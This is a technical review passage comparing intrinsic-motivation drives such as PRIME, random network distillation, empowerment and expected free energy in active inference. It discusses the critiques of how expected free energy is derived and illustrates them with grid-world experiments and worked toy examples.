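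With λ at 0.5, the paper's setting, PRIME's formula gives the television a score of −1.39, the dark room 0 and the button 0.69, so the robot presses the button first. The button's score then falls to 0, level with the dark room, while the television stays at −1.39, so the robot avoids the television.

The program that Furutanpey and Dustdar ran only approximates this formula. It estimates parameter information gain by counting how often the agent has taken an action in a given situation, and the reward is roughly inversely proportional to that count. It estimates the penalty from how much the outcomes of an action vary, and reduces the penalty when the next four steps are likely to bring something new. It also holds the reward function fixed for 1,000 steps at a time, so that the learning algorithm has a stable target.

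The PRIME experiments used two ten-by-ten grid worlds, with episodes of 100 steps. In Butterflies, six butterflies move at random, and the agent catches one by landing on the same square. In Maze, only the agent moves, and a winding corridor leads to a single exit. The reward-free agents received no signal for catching a butterfly or reaching the exit. Each agent had 15 training runs in each world, and PRIME used the same settings in both.

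One of the rivals, random network distillation (RND), is a form of prediction-error curiosity. A network learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, and its errors are largest for unfamiliar observations. The table gives averages over the middle half of the runs:

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Share of maze episodes reaching the exit, at its best |
|---|---|---|
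| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.78 |
| RND | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement between networks | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| SMIRL (surprise minimisation) | 2.70 | 0.00 |
| Agent trained on the task's reward | 4.16 | 1.00 |

An agent moving at random caught 2.29 butterflies, and one that went to the centre and stayed there caught 2.45. As Furutanpey and Dustdar expected, SMIRL failed in the maze and the disagreement agent did worse than chance with the butterflies. But RND did well in both worlds. It caught slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME and was more reliable in the maze, so the results do not show that an agent needs PRIME's formula to handle both kinds of world.

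The maze scores come from each agent's best 20 consecutive episodes. By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit in only 4% of episodes, and the other reward-free agents that had found it were also reaching it less often. This follows from flat preferences, which make the exit no better than any other square once the agent has learned the maze. The agent trained on reward kept reaching the exit in 14 of its 15 runs.

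The butterfly result is also partly due to how the designers set up the counts. PRIME counted the agent's square, its action and the number of butterflies left, but ignored where the butterflies were. Leaving out their positions is reasonable, since there is nothing to learn from random movement, but the agent did not have to discover this itself. Because the count included the number of butterflies left, each catch made every square count as new again, which gave the agent a reason to catch more. Furutanpey and Dustdar report that this was the main source of novelty.

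The experiments barely test the penalty itself, because butterflies disappear when caught and so leave no lasting source of noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave a test of noise avoidance to later work. The formula also brings back the dark-room problem, since an agent that has finished learning has only the penalty left, and a room where nothing happens has no penalty. Furutanpey and Dustdar reply that PRIME has no incentive to keep to a few states. That is true when it is choosing among predictable places, but if everywhere else were unpredictable, the dark room would be its best option.

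### Putting other drives into active inference

To show that other drives can replace expected free energy, Biehl and colleagues separated active inference into steps: updating beliefs, predicting the outcome of each action sequence, scoring the predictions, and choosing with a softmax. Expected free energy is used only as the scoring rule.

Several other drives can be written as scoring rules that use the same predictions as expected free energy does. Knowledge seeking is identical to parameter information gain. Predictive information is the mutual information between the agent's next few sensations and the ones after them. It is zero in the dark room, where nothing varies, and zero in front of the television, where one pattern doesn't help predict the next. It is high when sensations vary in a way the agent can predict. Empowerment can also be written this way, but the agent must predict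 some steps beyond the actions it is scoring to find out how many outcomes it could still reach.

With any of these drives, perception and action can still minimise a single quantity, because that quantity includes the softmax of the scores as an assumption about how the agent acts. Biehl and colleagues mostly set preferences aside as extrinsic, but noted that a designer could add the preference term to any of the drives. Their analysis is mathematical, with no simulations, so it shows that the drives are interchangeable in form but not which would work best in a body.

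### Variety under a constraint

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the drives also have a common purpose. Each favours variety, and they differ in what has to remain predictable:

| Drive | Variety the agent seeks | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain about states | Of observations | Each state must produce predictable observations |
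| Empowerment | Of observations | Each action must produce predictable observations |
| Occupancy maximisation | Of actions and next states | Nothing in the formula |

With flat preferences, expected free energy reduces to H(O) − H(O | S), which has the same form as empowerment's H(O) − H(O | A). Kiefer takes this as a sign that the two drives are closely connected, and cites a claim by Friston and others that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky.

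The formulas can still give different results for a particular situation. The robot in the doorway has 1.39 nats of empowerment but nothing to learn, because it knows all four rooms. A passenger at a train window learns a lot about the landscape but has no control over it. An infant with a sticker on its arm can use both kinds of drive, since it must locate the sticker and be able to move its hand there.

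Occupancy maximisation seems to need no constraint, yet its agents stay alive and behave as if they had goals. Their designers explain that the agents avoid death because it ends future variety, since they model death as a state with no further actions or changes. Kiefer objects that a real body becomes more disordered when it dies, so an agent that simply maximised entropy should find death attractive. He argues that these agents survive because the model already separates the agent's actions from the states of the world, and this separation works as a hidden requirement to go on existing.

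A defender could answer that an agent with β at zero counts only the variety of its own actions, and a dead agent has none, however disordered its body becomes. That answer covers the simulations, where Kiefer reports that β was zero by default. But giving it means accepting Kiefer's point, because it relies on the agent having a boundary and a set of actions. Kiefer adds that the agents in the published comparisons of these drives could see the whole state of the world. With no ambiguity, the comparisons tested expected free energy without one of its advantages.

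### What is distinctive about expected free energy

Neither part of expected free energy is unique to it. Knowledge seeking is the same as parameter information gain, and surprise minimisation with a long memory is close to a learned preference term. A designer can also run other drives using the methods of active inference and add preferences to them.

Expected free energy differs from other reward-free drives by including state information gain, the value of learning about what the agent cannot see. This gives the infant a reason to look for a touch even when it has nothing left to learn about how its body works. Prediction-error curiosity would also make it look, but would value an unreadable signal just as highly. PRIME leaves out state information gain, and its grid worlds had no hidden states. The drawback of state information gain is that an agent with a badly chosen model can stay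 interested in a noisy television indefinitely.

Expected free energy also differs in how its terms are weighted. A designer who adds preferences to empowerment or to prediction error has to decide how much each should count. The definition of expected free energy weights information gain and preference satisfaction equally, with both measured in nats, although robot builders often reweight them. This equal weighting is justified only if the definition itself is.

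Once learning is over, expected free energy also depends more on its preferences than the other drives do. Empowerment still gives a robot that knows its whole world a reason to stay near the doorway, and occupancy maximisation gives it a reason to keep moving.

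## Whether expected free energy is the right quantity to minimise

Active inference researchers argue that information and preferences should be weighted equally because the formula for expected free energy follows from what a creature must do to stay alive. If they are right, curiosity needs no separate justification, and an agent without external reward has a principled way to decide how much to explore. Otherwise, a designer has to choose the weighting and justify it by the behaviour it produces.

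### From staying alive to curiosity

The usual argument has four steps:

1. A living thing survives only within a limited range of conditions, so it must keep its average surprise low.
2. It cannot compute its surprise, but it can compute variational free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. It therefore minimises that.
3. Its choice of policy must follow the same rule, because an agent that expected to choose policies with high free energy would not be minimising free energy.
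4. The free energy of a future that the agent has not yet observed is expected free energy, G.

Since G rewards information gain, curiosity would then follow from self-maintenance.

Millidge and colleagues object to the last step, which they say the literature assumes implicitly. They extend variational free energy to a future moment as directly as they can, keeping its terms, making them depend on the policy and averaging over the observations the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

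F_future(π) = E( ln q(s | o, π) − ln p̃(o, s) ).

Expected free energy is

G(π) = E( ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ).

The formulas differ only in the belief they start from. Variational free energy uses the belief an agent holds after an observation, and so does the free energy of the future. Expected free energy uses the belief from before the observation. Subtracting G gives

F_future(π) − G(π) = E( ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π) ) = information gain,

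so G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. On this account, minimising free energy in the future does not produce curiosity. The definition of G adds it.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it can be split into two terms, one of which contains the information gain with a plus sign. If the preferences concern observations and inference is exact, the other term contains an equal bonus, and the two cancel. Only the expected surprise under the preferred prior remains, so the infant with flat preferences scores 1.099 for both looking at its arm and keeping still, and has no reason to look. If the preferences concern states, the penalty remains. With flat preferences over the four states, looking scores 1.386 and keeping still 0.693, because the formula then penalises varied observations, so the infant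 again has no reason to look.

There is also a problem with the bound in step 2. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, so lowering it limits how high expected surprise can be. With accurate inference, G is a lower bound, so lowering it puts no upper limit on expected surprise. For example, if an infant prefers the blank 1.3 times as much as each signal, expected surprise is 1.19 nats for looking and 0.93 for keeping still, but G is 0.83 for looking and 0.93 for keeping still. An infant that minimises G therefore chooses the more surprising action, contrary to step 1.

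A supporter can answer that looking now may reduce surprise later. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument, but point out that it is also the standard defence of exploration bonuses that designers add by hand. They tried to derive G from expected surprise and found that the derivation works only under an extra assumption, for example that observations and hidden states are independent. Under that assumption, the agent could learn nothing about hidden states from its observations, so the information gain would be zero.

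### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose a different starting point, which is that an agent should make the future it predicts match the future it prefers. The score is the divergence between the two:

D(π) = E( ln q(o, s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ).

The free energy of the expected future is an alternative to expected free energy (G). It splits into the same information gain as in G and a term that measures how far the observations expected in each state are from the preferred ones. Once an agent has received an observation, the formula reduces to variational free energy, so the agent can use one quantity for both perceiving and planning. G does not reduce in this way.

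With exact inference and preferences over observations, the beliefs about states cancel, and D becomes the risk, KL( q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o) ). It is therefore G without the ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues regard the missing ambiguity as an additional reason to explore, since it draws the agent towards states whose observations are uncertain. It also draws the agent towards noise. The table compares the three scores for the infant and for a robot that can watch a noisy television or sit in the dark. Both have flat preferences, the robot's over 16 random patterns and darkness, and the robot's model treats the television as a single state:

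| Score (lower is better) | Infant looks | Infant keeps still | Robot watches television | Robot sits in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Expected free energy | 0.73 | 1.10 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 2.83 |

The alternative has a clearer origin, but it strongly favours watching patterns that the robot knows to be random, whereas expected free energy gives the robot no reason to watch them. The alternative also replaces the premise about surprise with one about matching preferences, so it does not show that staying alive requires curiosity either.

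### Replies that make expected free energy a prior

Friston and his co-workers offer two defences. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues build G into the agent's model as a prior over policies:

−ln P(π) = E(π) + G(π),

where E(π) is the bias towards habitual policies. Before weighing any evidence, the agent believes that it will follow policies with low G. Inferring which policy it is following then minimises an ordinary variational free energy, and the softmax rule follows. The inference is genuine, but G enters as an assumption, so the objection now applies to the prior. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) takes the same position and describes G as a basis for optimal behaviour in two senses, one from Bayesian decision theory and the other from the theory of optimal experiments. That is a reason to like the formula, but it doesn't derive G from the need to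 keep surprise low.

The other defence, which Friston and colleagues consider more fundamental, comes from physics and starts from systems that settle into a characteristic range of states and stay there. Millidge and colleagues note that this route derives G as a special case of a Gibbs free energy, which then needs its own justification. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) says the derivation also assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that it is still unclear whether real environments satisfy this.

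In a newer reply, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) prove that an agent can take G into account while minimising ordinary variational free energy, if its model contains extra factors called epistemic priors. A 2025 version of the paper called the result the "Expected Free Energy theorem". The proof uses preferences over states.

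To see how it works, take an agent whose predictions agree with its model. Its ordinary free energy for a plan is then only the preference cost, −Σ q(s | π) ln p̃(s). Each epistemic prior adds one of the missing terms:

| Epistemic prior | What it makes more probable | Effect on the free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Over plans | Plans that keep many future states open | Subtracts the entropy of the predicted states, which turns the preference cost into risk |
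| Over states | States with predictable observations | Adds the ambiguity |
| Over observations and states together | Observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters | Subtracts the parameter information gain |

The total is G plus a complexity cost when the agent's beliefs depart from its model's predictions. In the T-shaped maze, Nuijten and colleagues treat the location of the reward as an unknown parameter, so the third prior favours visiting the cue. Their agent visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Without the priors, agents never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time.

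### Whether epistemic priors answer the objection

One of Millidge and colleagues' two complaints was that active inference needs a different objective for planning than for perception. The theorem largely resolves this, because planning and perception now both minimise variational free energy, and a builder can use the same optimisation methods for them.

The theorem does not resolve the other complaint, that nothing about minimising free energy requires curiosity. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors so that G would appear in the result. Someone who wanted an agent driven by empowerment could do the same by making each plan's prior probability proportional to the exponential of its empowerment. If any drive can be turned into free energy in this way, the conversion can't be a reason to choose one drive over another.

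The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the agent is still working out, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins. The agent therefore has to find beliefs that are optimal under priors that those same beliefs define. Variational free energy normally bounds the surprise of an observation under a fixed model, but here the model changes along with the beliefs.

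Some of the same researchers later made the construction more explicit in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026). They prove that adding the priors is equivalent to leaving the model unchanged and adding three kinds of entropy term to the objective. They write that the commitment specific to active inference lies entirely in the choice of these terms. This comes close to Millidge and colleagues' conclusion that the information term is an addition.

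They also found that the priors aren't enough for planning. An agent that infers its actions from the assumption that it will reach its goal can become too optimistic. For example, if it assumes that it ends up rich, it may infer that it buys a lottery ticket and wins. In 2024, Lázaro-Gredilla and others published a correction that adds the entropy of the agent's actions in each state to the objective. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* combines this correction with the epistemic terms. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds a fourth epistemic prior, for learning how states change, and also needs the planning correction.

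Millidge and colleagues do not oppose using G. If its derivation is unsettled, the case for using it depends on how agents that minimise it behave, and the new work includes some tests of that behaviour.

In RockSample, a standard test problem, an agent moves around a small grid with three rocks, each good or bad. It can check a rock from a distance, sample it, or leave for a reward of 1. Sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, the agent with the full set of corrections collected 98.7% of the good rocks and averaged a reward of 4.01, while the agents without the parameter information gain always went straight to the exit. In a harder grid world with hidden pits, the full agent succeeded in 40.7% of episodes, compared with 24.0% for the best alternative. But in a task of finding a key and unlocking a door, Nuijten and colleagues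 report a success rate of 89% both with the epistemic priors and with the planning correction alone. Curiosity made no difference there because the agent came across the key and the door as it moved around.

### Comparison with a Bayes-optimal agent

An agent could also solve RockSample without curiosity. It would need to foresee that it would sample the rock after a good reading and leave it alone after a bad one. Checking the rock is then useful because it improves a later choice. An agent that plans this way, accounting for every future change in its beliefs, follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward given what the agent knows.

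Decision theorists call the improvement the value of information. For a single observation followed by a single choice, Wei gives it as

value of information = Σ q(o) max_a E( r | o, a ) − max_a E( r | a ),

where r is the reward. The first part is the average reward if the agent chooses its action a after seeing the observation, and the second is the reward if it must choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when no observation would change the choice.

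For the rat in the T-shaped maze, the cue has a value of 1.6. If the rat's hunger doubles, this value also doubles, but the information gain stays the same.

Wei asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising G instead of following the Bayes-optimal policy. The standard version of G scores each plan as though the agent would not update its beliefs along the way, even though it will. Scoring plans this way misses the value of information, which the information-gain term in G partly makes up for. Wei proves an upper limit on the lost reward, and this limit is lower when G includes the information-gain term.

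The theorem is weaker support for minimising expected free energy than it may seem. A smaller upper bound on the loss does not guarantee a smaller loss, and the bound may shrink only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 2, the information term removes about 6% of the part of the bound that comes from ignoring future observations.

The assumptions are also strong. The designer must set preferences so that, on average, an observation improves the agent's prospects of preferred outcomes by more than it reduces what is left to learn. Every action the agents take must also provide at least 2 nats of information. An observation with fewer than eight possible outcomes cannot provide that much (ln 7 ≈ 1.95), which rules out the infant's signal and the rat's cue. Wei calls these assumptions conservative and adds that in many environments the uncertainty soon disappears,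 leaving little difference between the policies.

### Planning over future beliefs

Sophisticated inference, which computes expected free energy recursively, removes the flaw that the information gain term compensated for. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* tested how much this matters in a maze where the right move depends on chance.

The agent moves around a ring of five positions, one of which is the correct goal. It can set a dial that determines how reliably its moves work. With a low setting it is likely to fall into a safe exit worth 0.33. With the highest setting it earns 1 at the correct goal and loses 1 anywhere else on the ring. A cue identifies the goal, but on leaving it the agent lands at a random position, so it can't decide on its next move in advance. The results over 100 episodes were:

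| Agent | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors, later actions can depend on what happens | 100% | 98% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% |
| Planning correction, no epistemic priors | 0% | 44% |
| Standard G, fixed sequences of actions | 55% | 12% |
| Epistemic priors, later actions chosen in advance | 100% | 1% |

The last agent always sought the information but almost never benefited from it. It could replan after each observation, but each new plan was still a fixed sequence of actions. An information term can therefore lead an agent to a cue without enabling it to use what it learns. The score for standard G also depends on the details of the test. Nuijten and colleagues had measured a success rate of 61% with a slightly larger penalty for visiting the cue, among other differences.

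None of these agents was Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent would visit the cue just to get the reward, so the maze does not show that a planner that fully anticipates its own future beliefs also needs curiosity.

Wei argues that an agent that plans over its future beliefs and cares only about its preferences already follows the Bayes-optimal policy for those preferences. Sophisticated inference also includes information gain in its objective, so it counts the same knowledge twice, once for how it helps satisfy the preferences and once for its own sake. Friston and colleagues accept that their agent seeks information beyond what a particular task requires, and regard this as an advantage over reward-seeking.

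Because of the surplus, free knowledge can worsen the prospects of the infant with flat preferences, which never happens to a Bayes-optimal agent. While the infant doesn't know which arm was touched, its best score is 0.73 (lower is better), which it gets by looking. If someone tells it the answer, its best score rises to 1.10, because there is nothing left to find out.

### A box that is not worth opening

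Suppose a robot is planning its next two steps. It can reach its charging dock in one step. It can also use a step to open a box that contains a ball in one of eight equally likely colours. The colour has no bearing on the dock or on anything else the robot will ever do. The robot's preferred prior makes "docked" 4.5 times as probable as the sight of any one ball, a difference of 1.5 nats. The dock holds the robot once it arrives. In the table, a higher total means a lower G:

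| Plan | Information gain | Preference, relative to seeing a ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock and stay there | 0 | 1.5 + 1.5 | 3.00 |
| Open the box, then dock | 2.08 | 0 + 1.5 | 3.58 |

The robot opens the box. Whatever colour it finds, its best next step is still to dock, so the value of the information is zero. The robot has given up 1.5 nats of preference for knowledge that cannot improve any later choice. Planning over its future beliefs does not help, because all eight branches lead to the dock and the totals stay the same. With ten such boxes, the robot would open them all before docking.

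A designer can prevent this by strengthening the preferences. Wei describes multiplying the log preferences by λ, which has the same effect as dividing the information gain by λ. Here the robot docks first if λ is above 1.39. But a box with a hundred possible colours would need a λ above 3.07, and strong preferences can also suppress useful exploration. Fujii and Murata's robot arm, for example, lifted the lid of the pot only when its preference for the goal was very weak. The value of information needs no such adjustment, since it is zero for the box and positive for the rat's cue.

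The best defence of the surplus is that an agent can compute the value of information only if it has a list of the choices it will face. An infant has no such list, and something it learns today may matter in a situation that its model does not yet include. This defence works better for parameter information, such as how a muscle command moves the arm, than for state information, such as the colour of one ball. It also does not settle how much an agent should give up for knowledge with no known use.

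### How much weight information should have

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that chooses one query at a time and scores it by

β × information gain − expected cost,

where the cost estimates how far the outcome falls short of what the agent wants. Standard expected free energy corresponds to a weight β of 1. They prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth, and that its accumulated losses stay within a limit, if β is always at least as large as the lowest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available queries. If the best ratio comes from a query with an expected cost of 1 and a gain of 0.5 nats, for example, β must be at least 2.

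This condition does not single out a weight of 1. As the agent learns, each query brings less information, so the required weight rises unless the expected cost falls just as quickly. But doubling the weight also doubles the number of queries after which the theorem guarantees a given accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that too little curiosity leaves the agent stuck with a poor choice and too much wastes effort, and they suggest adjusting the weight as the agent learns.

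Their proof also assumes that the agent can make any query at any step. A robot has to move to where it can learn something, and the agent in the proof looks only one query ahead, so it could not weigh a long journey against what it would learn there.
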